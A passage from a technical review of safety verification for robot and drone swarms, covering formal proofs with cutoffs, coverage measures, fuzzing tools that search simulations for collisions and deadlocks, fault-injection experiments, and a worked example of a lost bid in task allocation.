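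This result seems to conflict with the 2015 proof that the alpha algorithm fails even without faulty robots. The starting conditions may explain the difference. In the later model, the robots collectively face every direction at the start, while in the failing run from 2015, two robots set off east and one west. The tolerable share of faulty robots may not be a fixed property of the algorithm.

Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano later wrote a program that computes the smallest share of faulty robots that breaks a rule (*Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*). The share was again 33% for the alpha algorithm with steering faults only, and 50% for robots that carry an object together and average the directions their neighbours broadcast.

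For swarms above the cutoff, the theorem guarantees the rule only when the faulty share is more than 1/d below the computed share, where d is a number the user chooses. The team set d equal to the cutoff, which was 4 for the alpha algorithm and 2 for the carrying robots. For the alpha algorithm, the guarantee for large swarms therefore covers only faulty shares below 1/3 − 1/4, or about 8%. For the carrying robots, there is no guarantee for large swarms, because 1/2 − 1/2 is zero. A larger d would give a stronger guarantee but require more checks. The 2017 result is better evidence for large swarms, because it comes from checking the one-in-four case directly.

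Some swarms have no cutoff, so the search for one may run forever, and no program can settle every question of this kind. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) proves that no program can decide in every case whether robots on a ring of any size obey a safety rule if each robot moves at its own pace. A program can always decide this if the robots move in step, and for a certain class of algorithms it can do so even when they don't. Real drones run on separate clocks and exchange late messages, which makes a general proof harder to obtain.

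### What the models leave out

The robots in the alpha proofs move one square at a time on a small grid, and a robot that leaves on the east side reappears on the west. The models leave out momentum, wind and position error. In the models of Dixon and colleagues, radio contact is perfect within a fixed number of squares and absent beyond it. The 2015 model of Kouvaros and Lomuscio also omits collision avoidance, which their method could not handle. These proofs can reveal a flaw in a coordination rule, but they cannot show that drones following the rule will stay apart in flight. They also cannot reveal the growing oscillations that delayed messages cause, because the modelled robots cannot overshoot.

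Hybrid automata bring continuous movement back into the model. They switch between a few modes, and in each mode equations describe how quantities such as position or time change. Schupp and colleagues used software that computes which states these models can reach, and tested it on a simple swarm that has to synchronise without a central coordinator. Their method covers cases that testing would miss, but a ten-drone swarm with realistic flight and radio would be a much larger problem.

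Simulation data can make a formal model more realistic, but some detail is lost when the data is simplified. Before checking their cloakroom model, Abeywickrama and colleagues averaged the data from 1,000 simple simulations and sorted the resulting probabilities into five equal bands. An event that occurred in only one run would barely change the average and could disappear inside a band. If it did, the model checker would examine every state of a model that omits the event.

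### Do coverage measures help?

Coverage measures how much of the state space, or of the swarm's behaviour, a set of tests has exercised. Since nobody can list every state, engineers usually describe each run by a few numbers, divide the range of each number into bands, and count how many combinations of bands the tests have reached. For a swarm, the numbers might be the smallest distance between drones, the share of messages lost and the longest time without progress. With ten bands for each, there are 1,000 combinations.

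Tests with full coverage can still miss a failure. In the wind example, engineers could divide the range from 0 to 6 metres per second into six equal bands and test winds of 0.8, 1.8, 2.8, 3.8, 4.8 and 5.8. All six runs would be safe and every band would count as covered, yet the drones would collide at 3.3. Narrower bands would catch this case, but with many variables the number of combinations of bands would grow as quickly as the state space.

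The score also depends on the measure. *QED* (2020), a study that evolves controllers for robot swarms, compares several methods by sorting the behaviours they produce into 4,096 cells. One method scored 26 for coverage and another 55. A different measure, the average distance between the filled cells, gave every method nearly the same score, between 0.60 and 0.62. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore also compares how the simulations end, and separately counts the cells in which a test found a fault. That count shows how varied the discovered failures are, but not how many remain undiscovered.

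There is more direct evidence from cars than from swarms on whether coverage helps find failures. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted faults in the software of a simple simulated car and compared tests chosen to cover many different situations with randomly generated tests. The two approaches found faults about equally well, with a very slight advantage for coverage. Hawkins and Alexander expect a larger benefit with more complex software, but did not test that in this experiment.

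*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) tested a car with one to five simulated pedestrians. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. In small groups, pedestrians that made more sophisticated decisions produced a greater number of interesting tests but covered fewer situations, partly because each test ended as soon as it became interesting. Choosing tests by coverage alone would therefore have favored the less useful ones.

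Neither car experiment supports treating a high coverage score as proof that few failures remain. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in testing. For example, if no run has lost more than 10% of its messages, engineers know they have not tested the swarm under heavy message loss.

### When a small swarm can stand in for a large one

A proven cutoff is the strongest reason to use a small swarm in place of a large one. Without a cutoff, success at one swarm size doesn't guarantee success at the next. Three robots are enough to settle the contact rule for the alpha algorithm, but two would have given the wrong answer, as would three drones at the four-drone crossing.

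Some swarm behaviour appears only above a minimum number of robots. Dixon and colleagues describe a related algorithm in which a swarm moves towards a beacon, which typically takes at least five robots. A smaller group may therefore fail a test that the full swarm would pass. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) likewise deals with rules that hold only above some number of participants. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a procedure that decides whether a swarm has a given emergent property, and applies it to the beta algorithm. The procedure works only for swarms that fit the paper's formal model.

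Other failures are too rare to notice in a small swarm. Suppose each pair of drones has a one-in-ten-million chance of colliding during a mission, independently of the other pairs. A 50-drone swarm has 1,225 pairs and a collision in about one mission in 8,200, so 3,000 simulated missions would probably all be free of collisions. That result would seem to show that collisions happen in at most one mission in 1,000. But a swarm of 250 of the same drones has 31,125 pairs and a collision in about one mission in 320, which is three times that limit.

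A shared radio channel can create a sharper threshold. If each drone sends ten messages a second and the channel can carry 1,000, 100 drones fill it. Fifty drones would use half of it, while 250 would try to send two and a half times what it can carry. A simulator that delivers every message would show no difference between these two swarms. Crowding can also cause problems that appear only in large swarms, as in Horaira's jams of 150 and 300 drones.

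The effect of swarm size on average performance may be easier to predict. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes more than two million simulations of a battle between swarms, a search under losses and a pursuit of scattering targets. It combines quantities such as the numbers and characteristics of the two sides into dimensionless ratios. The results from many different swarms then fall on a single curve for each scenario when plotted against an "effective swarm size". In the battle, the defenders win once they have about twice the attackers' effective number. The paper's formulas apply only to the models it studied. The curves predict outcomes such as victory or the time needed to catch every target, so even an accurate curve would hardly change if one mission in 1,000 ended in deadlock.

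## Experiments that search simulations automatically for failures

Because average results can hide rare failures, several research groups have searched simulations of swarms for them automatically. Most of their programs add a hostile disturbance, such as an intruding drone or a false position, so their results are harder to apply to ordinary missions.

### Measuring what influenced each drone

Jung, Ahad and colleagues (*SWARMFLAWFINDER*, 2022) sent an extra drone into simulated missions to see whether it could make a swarm fail without touching it. Their program, SwarmFlawFinder, varies where the extra drone starts and which of four simple movement patterns it follows, such as staying close to one member of the swarm. A mission fails if swarm members hit each other or an obstacle, or if the mission takes more than about twice its usual time. Crashes into the extra drone do not count as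 failures.

Fuzzers for ordinary software usually favour inputs that make the program execute new lines of code. This works badly for a swarm, because every drone repeats the same control loop and a few runs execute most of the code. Jung's team instead measured how much each object influenced each drone. At every time step, their program recalculates a drone's position with one object missing: an obstacle, the extra drone or another member of the swarm. The further the position shifts, the more that object influenced the drone. Suppose the position shifts by 30 centimetres without the extra drone, 15 without a wall and 5 without a neighbour. The shifts total 50 centimetres, so the three objects contributed 60%, 30% and 10%. The team calls these percentages the degree of causal contribution.

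The program compares each run's percentages over time with those of earlier runs. It makes a large change for the next run if the percentages look familiar, and a small one if they are new, so that it explores similar conditions. Unlike the distance score in the wind example, the percentages do not measure how close a run came to failure.

The team found 46 swarm algorithms with public code, but only 26 ran, and most of those involved no real cooperation or could not accept an extra drone, which left four. One of the four, Adaptive Swarm, was written for a master's thesis and flies a formation to a destination. The team tested it with 4 drones, two search algorithms with 8 and 10, and a search-and-rescue algorithm with 15.

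The program searched each algorithm for 24 hours, and 4,684 runs failed. After grouping similar runs, the team counted 42 distinct failures with 15 root causes. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42. Several came from simple omissions. In Adaptive Swarm, the leader has no code for avoiding its followers, because the developer assumed it would always stay well ahead of them. The leader also measures the swarm's progress by the average position of all the drones, so it can fly on while one follower is stuck behind a wall, until the whole swarm stalls. In one of the search algorithms, drones bid for tasks, but a crashed drone can still receive one, and the swarm then waits for it indefinitely. The program detected this deadlock when the run exceeded the time limit. The team also reproduced three of Adaptive Swarm's failures with four real drones in a laboratory.

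To see what the guidance contributed, the team ran a version of the search that ignored the percentages and stayed close to a previous run only if that run had failed. This version found 23 of the 42 failures, and 33 when the team confined it to the region that the guided search had explored. In Adaptive Swarm, the confined version produced slightly more failing runs than the guided search (1,589 against 1,554) but fewer distinct failures (16 against 20).

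To measure how much the searches covered, the team collected a nearly full range of contribution patterns by placing the extra drone at points 20 centimetres apart. In 24 hours, the guided search found an average of 63.5% of these patterns, and the unguided version found 28.5%.

Fixes can also interfere with each other. When the team tested each fix in a new 24-hour search, the flaw it targeted was gone. Combining all the fixes for Adaptive Swarm eliminated the crashes, but 104 runs stalled or finished late. One fix made the leader wait for stragglers and another made the drones react more strongly to obstacles, and together they left the swarm stuck. After the team halved the changes to two settings, another 24-hour search found no failures.

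### Searching the swarm's own settings

A year earlier, *Swarmbug* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2021) used the same percentages to correct badly chosen settings in missions without an opponent. Swarmbug starts with a mission that fails. It identifies the object that had the most influence just before the failure, then changes one setting at a time, doubling it or cutting it by 80%, to see which change alters that influence. It tests the promising changes from many starting positions and ranks them by how little they alter the swarm's normal behaviour.

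In one Adaptive Swarm mission, a moving obstacle drove one follower towards another. The second follower had to avoid two drones and the obstacle and also keep its place in the formation. These demands nearly cancelled out, so it barely moved, and the obstacle hit it. Swarmbug prevented the crash by doubling the distance at which drones react to objects, from 15 to 30 centimetres, so that they avoided the obstacle sooner. Doubling the spacing between drones to 1.4 metres also prevented the crash, but it changed the formation, so Swarmbug ranked it lower.

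The team tested four algorithms, three with 20 drones and one with six, and found better settings for a failure in each. For Howard's algorithm, Swarmbug at first found no setting that helped. The percentages hardly changed until the crash, which led the team to discover that the code detected an obstacle only after a drone had hit it. They had to change the code before any setting could work.

Swarmbug's tests also show that a short set of ordinary runs can miss failures. With one new setting, the repaired version of Howard's algorithm passed all 100 ordinary runs but failed in 614 of 6,311 guided runs, or about 10%. The guided runs deliberately included unusual starting positions, so this is not the failure rate of ordinary missions.

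A test with real drones gave similar cause for caution. Without using Swarmbug, the team raised Adaptive Swarm's reaction distance from 30 to 40 centimetres, and the swarm completed 200 simulated missions without a crash. When six small real drones flew with this setting, two of them collided. With Swarmbug's setting of 60 centimetres, the real drones finished safely. The collision shows that the simulations did not capture something that mattered in flight, but a single collision is too little evidence to tell how much safer the larger distance is.

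### Following influence through the swarm

The cascade described earlier, in which a false position for one drone led another into an obstacle, came from a line of work that began with *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023). SwarmFuzz shifts one drone's reported position by a fixed 5 or 10 metres. It varies which drone gets the false position, which other drone it watches, whether the error points left or right, and when the error starts and ends. The failure score is the smallest distance between the watched drone and an obstacle.

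Five drones give 20 combinations of a misled drone and a watched one, and 15 drones give 210. To choose among them, the program first runs the mission undisturbed and finds the moment when the drones are closest together. For that moment, it draws a graph that links two drones if a false position for one would push the other towards the obstacle. It then estimates each drone's influence from these links using PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. The program starts with the drones that pass nearest the obstacle and pairs each with the most influential partner. For each pair, it uses gradient descent to adjust the timing of the error, moving it step by step in whichever direction reduces the distance to the obstacle.

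All the failures this program found were in the Vicsek flocking algorithm. Yao and colleagues (2026) renamed it SwarmFuzzGraph and built a second program, SwarmFuzzBinary, to find failures in the Olfati-Saber algorithm. SwarmFuzzBinary drops the graph and tries every pair. It compares a mission without an error to one in which the error lasts throughout. If the watched drone passes an object on the left in one mission and on the right in the other, some duration in between should make it hit the object. The program tests the middle of the range, keeps the half in which the drone changes sides, and repeats. Ten steps narrow the range about a thousandfold.

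This shortcut can miss failures because it stops searching for any drone that passes on the same side in both missions, even if that drone would crash at some intermediate duration. The halving also assumes that the drone's path shifts smoothly, but a small change in a swarm can make a drone's path jump from one side of an object to the other.

Yao's team ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and position error. The table gives the percentage of missions in which each program found a failure.

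| Program and algorithm | Error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

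SwarmFuzzGraph averages 48.8%. SwarmFuzzBinary averages 60.2% for Vicsek and 86.5% for Olfati-Saber, but for Vicsek it needed 4.2 times as many search steps as SwarmFuzzGraph.

The 2023 study counted only collisions with an obstacle, while the 2026 study also counts drones that stop making progress and collisions between drones. In one Olfati-Saber case, a drone stopped because it was trapped between an obstacle and its neighbours, and another drone then flew into it.

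### Scoring runs against written rules

*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines several kinds of failure in one score by using rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. A rule might require a drone always to stay at least 1 metre from any obstacle. The logic gives each rule a margin instead of a pass or fail. At 1.5 metres from the obstacle the margin is +0.5, and at 0.8 metres it is −0.2. Because the rule must hold throughout the run, the margin for the whole run is the lowest value at any moment. A search can therefore favour runs with lower margins even before it finds one that breaks the rule.

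RSFuzz has five rules, covering distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing between drones and progress towards the goal. It scales the margins by which each drone avoids breaking these rules, adds them up for each drone and averages the totals over the swarm. At each step it picks the drone best connected to others nearby, tries several positions for a disturbing drone around it, and keeps the position that gives the lowest average. The disturbing drone has to fly to its new position in one version but can appear there instantly in the other, so some of the failures the second version finds may require movements that no single aircraft could make.

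Zhou's team tested Adaptive Swarm, the search-and-rescue algorithm from the SwarmFlawFinder study, and Howard's algorithm, with 4 to 20 drones. They ran 2,000 missions for each swarm size. Between 52% and 99.5% of the missions failed when the disturbing drone had to fly, and between 66% and 99.9% failed when it could jump.

In Adaptive Swarm, RSFuzz missed all three of the stalled or slow missions that SwarmFlawFinder had found. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the crowded course, where the obstacle rule dominated the combined score and the search made drones crash before they could run out of time. They suggest giving more weight to progress. Their published formula for progress may also be part of the problem. It subtracts the swarm's current distance to the goal from its next distance, so the score falls when the swarm advances. If the program uses the formula as printed, the search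 favours runs in which the swarm advances over runs in which it stalls.

Averaging can also hide a problem with a single drone. In a swarm of 20, the average falls by 0.05 if one drone loses one point. It falls by the same amount if every drone has a harmless loss of 0.05, so the search treats the two cases the same.

Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) also used temporal logic in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*. Their program, Raven, searches for false data that stays within normal sensor noise but still disrupts collision avoidance. Stochastic optimisation guides the search by making partly random changes and using the results to choose better ones. The team tested two avoidance methods: ORCA, which developed from the reciprocal velocity obstacles described earlier, and GLAS, which learns from a central planner's examples. A single false input could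 push robots off course or make them collide.

Raven found five design flaws in the two methods. Yeke's team ran their tests in a simple simulator, in a more detailed one and on palm-sized quadcopters called Crazyflies. A flaw that appears in all three settings is unlikely to be a quirk of one simulator.

### Searching the timing of mode changes

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) presents SaFUZZ, a program that looks for failures that happen without an attacker. It tests how a drone's flight controller, mission software and human operator interact. The controller has modes such as holding position or returning home, the mission software has its own states, and the operator can override both. SaFUZZ waits until a simulated drone reaches a chosen combination of mode and state, then sends a command after a random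 delay. It can also vary the wind, GPS quality and compass interference.

SaFUZZ uses a decision tree, rather than a distance score, to label each run as a pass, a failure or an invalid test. Invalid tests include runs that never reached the intended situation, so those runs don't count as evidence that the software is safe. SaFUZZ then groups similar failures and runs more tests around a typical and an unusual example from each group.

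One test switched the drone to position-hold mode during take-off. All 20 runs failed when the command came within a second, 65% failed when it came after 1 to 5 seconds, and none failed when it came after 5 to 10 seconds. Every failure in the middle group occurred while the autopilot was still in its initial stabilising mode. Once the mission software had control, the same command worked. The team checked their simulated findings on real drones.

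In a swarm, this could become a group failure. Suppose ten drones take off one second apart and the operator orders them all to hold position. The first few may obey while the last few do not, even though all ten run the same software. Many swarm simulations model each drone as a point and would miss this failure, because they leave out the flight controller's modes.

### What a success rate measures

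The earlier comparison of guided and random searches showed that a tool's success rate measures the search, not the swarm. Zhou and colleagues found the same effect when they tested Adaptive Swarm with the same four drones and several ways of choosing the disturbance:

| Choice of disturbance | Failed missions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Random drone and position | 278 of 2,000 | 14% |
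| SwarmFlawFinder | 1,521 of 2,000 | 76% |
| RSFuzz, disturbing drone flies | 1,803 of 2,000 | 90% |
| RSFuzz, disturbing drone jumps | 1,947 of 2,000 | 97% |

The success rate of a search also depends on the number of attempts. Yao and colleagues count a mission as a success for their program if it finds at least one disturbance that makes the mission fail. If 1% of all possible disturbances made each mission fail, twenty random attempts would find one in about 18% of missions (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), and a hundred attempts would find one in about 63%. None of these studies measured how often each disturbance occurs in operation, which is necessary for estimating the real failure rate.

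Failure rates from different papers cannot be ranked against each other because the papers count different things. Yao's percentages describe missions that each received many attempts, while Zhou's describe single missions in which the search adjusts the disturbance as the drones fly. The definition of failure also varies. For the search-and-rescue algorithm, Jung and colleagues counted crashes between drones. Zhou's team found that the drones all took off from one point and collided before they could spread out, and that the algorithm's author had not treated such collisions as failures. The team stopped counting these collisions and removed the spacing rule from the score.

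"Random" search means different things in different studies. Jung's unguided version stayed close to a run that had failed, and in Adaptive Swarm it produced 82% as many failing runs as SwarmFlawFinder. In Zhou's comparison, random search kept choosing drones and positions at random and produced only 18% as many. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a swarm. Zhou's team included Howard's algorithm as cooperative, but the SwarmFlawFinder study had excluded it because the algorithm's drones do not cooperate.

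SwarmFuzzBinary's averages of 60.2% and 86.5% come from the same paper, but they do not show that Olfati-Saber is less safe than Vicsek, because the two were tested on different missions. The Vicsek missions had one obstacle on a direct route, whereas the Olfati-Saber missions had 14 in a square 300 metres across.

Zhou's direct comparison of RSFuzz with SwarmFlawFinder is more informative because both tools were tested on the same algorithms with the same number of missions. In Adaptive Swarm, RSFuzz found 24 or 25 distinct failures, depending on the version, and SwarmFlawFinder found 20. But RSFuzz missed the stalls, so it would be the worse choice for an engineer worried about deadlock. One weakness of the comparison is that Zhou's team had to rewrite SwarmFlawFinder's code for the search-and-rescue algorithm from the published description, because the original was not public.

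### Failures without an opponent

Many of the flaws that an opponent exposed could also cause failures without one. A swarm that waits indefinitely for a crashed drone will do so whatever caused the crash. The search-and-rescue algorithm chooses detours without checking them for obstacles, which could cause a crash at any cluttered site. A bird or passing aircraft could have the same effect as the extra drone, although it would be unlikely to follow the exact path that the search selected.

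SwarmFuzz's failures are harder to apply to ordinary missions. Without the false position, none of its simulated missions ended in a collision. An error of 5 or 10 metres is within the normal range for GPS, but the program applies a constant error to only one drone, at the worst moment. Natural GPS errors often shift nearby receivers in the same direction, which leaves the distances between them almost unchanged. Yao's team also left out wind and other environmental noise. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often a cascade would start by chance.

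The most direct evidence comes from a small part of Zhou's study. The team ran 50 undisturbed missions for each of nine combinations of algorithm and swarm size. Between one and three missions failed in each set, for a total of 14 failures in 450 missions, or about 3%. The samples are too small to give precise rates, since one failure in 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 11%. Zhou's team analysed the causes of failures in disturbed missions but not of these 14, which matter most for ordinary missions.

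Swarmbug and SaFUZZ show that a search can vary settings, starting positions or the timing of commands instead of using an opponent. Message delay and loss would be obvious additions for a swarm, but SwarmFlawFinder, Swarmbug, SwarmFuzz and RSFuzz do not vary them. These four tools therefore do not test for the growing oscillations and other failures that depend on late messages.

### How far results from small swarms extend

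SwarmFuzz's success rates rise with swarm size in every row of the table above, from 5 to 15 drones. Yao and colleagues attribute this to crowding, since larger swarms are denser. But the program also has more pairs to choose from, 210 instead of 20, and so more chances to find a failure. The experiment does not separate the two effects. The trend can't be extrapolated to larger swarms in general, because a swarm of 50 with more space between its drones might be safer than the crowded swarm of 15.

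The type of failure can also change with swarm size. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of Adaptive Swarm, collisions between drones made up 10% of failures with four drones, 34% with six and 68% with eight. Testing only four drones would have suggested that obstacles were the main danger. Howard's algorithm showed no such trend, with collisions between drones making up 76% of failures with six drones, 56% with eight and 68% with ten. Repairs may not work at other sizes either. Jung and colleagues warn that a Swarmbug setting that works for four drones may fail for eight.

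Larger swarms also make these searches slower. Zhou's team calculated that SwarmFlawFinder needs 26,600 extra calculations to score one 700-second mission with 15 drones, because it must remove each of 19 objects at each of 1,400 time steps. With 100 drones and the same surroundings, it would need 145,600, and SwarmFuzzBinary would have 9,900 pairs to try.

Some failures cannot appear in swarms this small. In the earlier example, fifteen drones would use only 15% of the shared radio channel, so even a search with a realistic radio model would not find the overload.

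## Experiments that inject faults and stale information

Engineers inject faults by disabling an agent, a sensor or a link in the swarm and observing what happens, whereas the search tools in the previous section mostly disturb healthy drones from outside. Fault injection directly tests the belief that swarms are robust because they have spare members.

### Why a partial failure can be worse than a total one

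*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2006) tested that belief and found that a robot's partial failure could do more harm than its total failure. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert, 2023) concludes from this work that engineers must test each kind of failure separately, because one kind may be disastrous in a single robot while another barely matters even when many robots have it.

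In the alpha algorithm, robots turn back when they have too few neighbours in radio range. If a robot's battery dies, its radio stops transmitting, so the others no longer count it as a neighbour and it becomes an obstacle. If only its motors fail, its radio keeps transmitting, so the others keep counting it and turning back to stay near it. Researchers call such a robot an anchor.

Drones that have to stay together face the same problem. Suppose ten drones set out on a 1,000-metre leg at 5 metres per second, with orders to stay within 50 metres of one another. One has a weak motor and can fly at only 1 metre per second. If it drops out completely, the other nine arrive after 200 seconds. If it keeps flying and broadcasting its position, the other nine need at least about 950 seconds to arrive while staying within 50 metres of it.

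### What happens as the swarm grows

Adding drones to a swarm provides more spares but also makes failures more frequent. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe and Millard, 2023) cites a study of robots that ran for about eight hours between failures. If drones failed at that rate, a swarm of 50 would have a failure about every ten minutes.

In a half-hour mission, each drone would have a 6% chance of failing. If failed drones simply disappeared and any 40 of the 50 could do the job, the mission would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. But if one failure in five created an anchor that stopped the whole swarm, adding drones would make the swarm less reliable, because the chance of finishing without an anchor would fall from 89% for 10 drones to 54% for 50 and 5% for 250.

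These figures are invented, but Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. Under the worst kind of partial failure, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew.

The calculation assumes that a swarm never escapes from an anchor. In practice the healthy robots may eventually free themselves, after what Bjerknes and Winfield call the self-repair time. At the failure rates above, a new anchor would appear about every 48 minutes in a swarm of 50 and every 10 minutes in a swarm of 250. If self-repair took 15 minutes, the smaller swarm would usually recover before the next anchor appeared, but the larger one usually would not.

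Spare members can also get in the way when nothing is broken. Milner and colleagues simulated robots that fetch items in a 10-metre by 10-metre warehouse. In 500 seconds, 50 robots delivered 56 items and 100 delivered 74, but 150 delivered only 69.

### Comparing a faulty robot with an absent one

Milner and colleagues ran the warehouse task with 25 robots and made one, two or three of them faulty, then repeated it with the same number removed instead. Comparing the two separates the harm a faulty robot does from the loss of its work. The table gives the number of items delivered in each case. With all 25 robots working, the swarm delivered 39.

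| Robots affected | Removed | Always signal that they are in the delivery area | Cannot pick up items | Cannot communicate | Cannot deliver items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 12 |

Two robots that could not deliver items cut output by 62%, while removing two robots cut it by 10%. Because the robots had to deliver items in a fixed order, a faulty robot that picked up the next item blocked every item after it.

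Milner's team turned these comparisons into two measures. For fault tolerance, they take the percentage change in output with faulty robots and subtract the percentage change with those robots removed. With two robots that cannot deliver, this gives −62 − (−10), or about −51 using unrounded figures, so the swarm would do better without them. For robustness, they add the percentage of faulty robots to the percentage change in output. The result is positive if the percentage drop in output is smaller than the percentage of faulty robots. With the same two faulty robots, robustness is −62 + 8, or about −54.

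The two measures can give different results. With three robots that could not pick up items, the swarm lost 12% of its working robots but only 10% of its output, so it counts as robust. But it delivered 35 items, one fewer than when those three were removed, so it does not count as fault-tolerant. A difference of one item means little, since the swarm also delivered one item more with three robots removed than with two, but the fall from 39 to 15 is far too large to dismiss.

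A single robot that could not deliver had no effect on the total, so an engineer who injected one fault at a time would have approved the swarm and missed the most serious problem in the table. Three robots that always claimed to be in the delivery area lowered the output only from 39 to 35, even though this false claim should mislead robots carrying an item, which head for whichever neighbour was most recently there.

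### Faults that develop gradually

Milner's robots were broken from the start, but real hardware often wears out slowly. O'Keeffe and Millard simulated five robots digging a tunnel 80 centimetres wide, and let dust gradually degrade their sensors, digging tools or motors. They ran ten trials for each number of affected robots, from none to five, and each trial lasted 15 simulated minutes.

Worn sensors did the least harm. Robots could find their position through one another, and the tunnel never got deeper than 1.6 metres, so one robot with good sensors was enough to link the others to the entrance. When all five had worn sensors, the swarm lost track of its position in every run. O'Keeffe and Millard expect that in a larger area, fewer faulty robots would be enough to cause the same failure.

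Robots with worn digging tools did more damage. They stayed at the tunnel face, unable to dig, and kept working robots away from it until their batteries ran low and they went back to recharge. Robots with worn motors eventually stopped in the tunnel with empty batteries. In both cases the harm depended on the narrow space, a constraint drones would face inside a building but not over open fields.

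### Losing agents outright

When a robot fails completely, the damage depends on how much the others relied on it. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes a swarm of quadcopters and ground robots that arranges itself into a temporary hierarchy. Each robot sends sensor readings to the robot above it and receives instructions from it. The robot at the top, called the brain, coordinates the rest. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over.

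In five trials with real robots, the team shut down robots permanently during a mission. When a ground robot failed, the rest stayed connected and finished. When a quadcopter failed, some of the healthy ground robots below it in the hierarchy lost their connection, which is a small cascade. The remaining quadcopter took over the ground robots it could reach and carried on.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated 65 robots, giving each a one-in-three chance of failing in one version and a two-in-three chance in another. They ran each version 50 times, and the available robots reorganised themselves in every run. "Available" excludes robots that had failed or were stuck, so some healthy robots may have been unable to continue.

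The team then cut vision or radio communication for all 65 robots at once, for half a second, one second or 30 seconds. They ran 50 trials of each combination, 300 in all. The swarm re-established itself every time and left behind at most three robots. The average position error rose by less than 0.7 metres and then fell. With no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate for each combination could still be up to about 6%, by the 3/N rule.

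These results may not extend to much larger swarms. The robots recover by rebuilding the hierarchy, and in separate simulations they built it from scratch. Swarms of up to 125 robots always finished within the time limit, but swarms of 220 to 250 failed to in about a fifth of the runs.

The outages were also total radio failures that affected all the robots alike, so no robot heard a message that its neighbour missed. A weak link between two drones can be harder to handle, because both keep working with different information.

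*Exploration and Coverage with Swarms of Settling Agents* (Rappel, Ben-Asher and Bruckstein, 2022) describes another swarm in which drones depend on one another in a chain. Drones enter an unknown building one at a time, and some of them land and become beacons for those that follow. A landed drone signals "closed" once the area beyond it is full. The signal passes back from drone to drone, and when it reaches the entrance, the operator knows the search has covered the whole building.

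The team proved that their methods fill the building completely if landed drones stay in place and work forever. Suppose a drone fails in a corridor of five cells, numbered from the entrance. Under the rule, if the drone in cell 3 dies before it can signal, the drone in cell 2 keeps waiting, and the corridor never closes unless another drone fills the gap. The operator can see that something is wrong. If the drone in cell 3 instead signals "closed" by mistake while cells 4 and 5 are still empty, the drones in cells 2 and 1 repeat the error. This partial failure is again worse than the total one, because the operator believes that the search is complete although no drone has entered the last two cells.

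### One lost bid

A group of drones can also fail when each drone works correctly but their records disagree. Suppose drones A, B and C have to search three buildings along a straight road, at the 0, 110 and 300-metre marks. A is 40 metres before the first building, B is at the 50-metre mark and C is at the 220-metre mark.

The drones share out the work by bidding. In the bidding rule of Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, a healthy drone's bid is its distance to the task multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 1, the bids are:

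| Drone | Building 1 | Building 2 | Building 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 150 | 340 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 250 |
| C | 220 | 110 | 80 |

Each drone broadcasts its three bids in one message and then works out the assignment itself. The lowest bidder gets building 1, the lower of the remaining two gets building 2, and the last drone gets building 3. If every message arrives, all three drones assign building 1 to A, building 2 to B and building 3 to C.

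Now suppose B does not receive A's message. B computes the assignment using only its own bids and C's, so it gives itself building 1, gives C building 2, and leaves building 3 unassigned. A and C have all the bids and still use the original assignment. A and B both fly to building 1, and C flies to building 3. No drone flies to building 2, because A and C assigned it to B, while B assigned it to C.

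The effect of the lost message depends on whether the drones can change their assignments. If they bid again for every building after flying 20 metres, and all the messages arrive this time, B turns round because A is closer to building 1. B is now 80 metres from building 2, when it should have been 40 metres away. The lost message has added 40 metres to B's flight, or 8 seconds at 5 metres per second.

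Designers may prefer to make claims final so that drones do not keep swapping tasks. A and B then both search building 1. When they finish, B's record shows building 2 as taken and building 3 as free, so B bids for building 3 in the next round. No other drone bids for it, because the records of A and C show no free buildings. B flies to building 3, where C is already working. The swarm has now duplicated two searches, and no drone has searched building 2. If the mission ends only when all three buildings have been searched, the drones will wait forever, even though every message after the first round arrived.

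A and C could have noticed the mistake when B bid for building 3, because their records listed B as busy at building 2. But they would catch it only if their software compared new bids with old claims. Making claims expire unless the claimant renews them, as in Horaira's formation study, would also solve the problem. B never claimed building 2, so it would never renew the claim, and the building would become free again.

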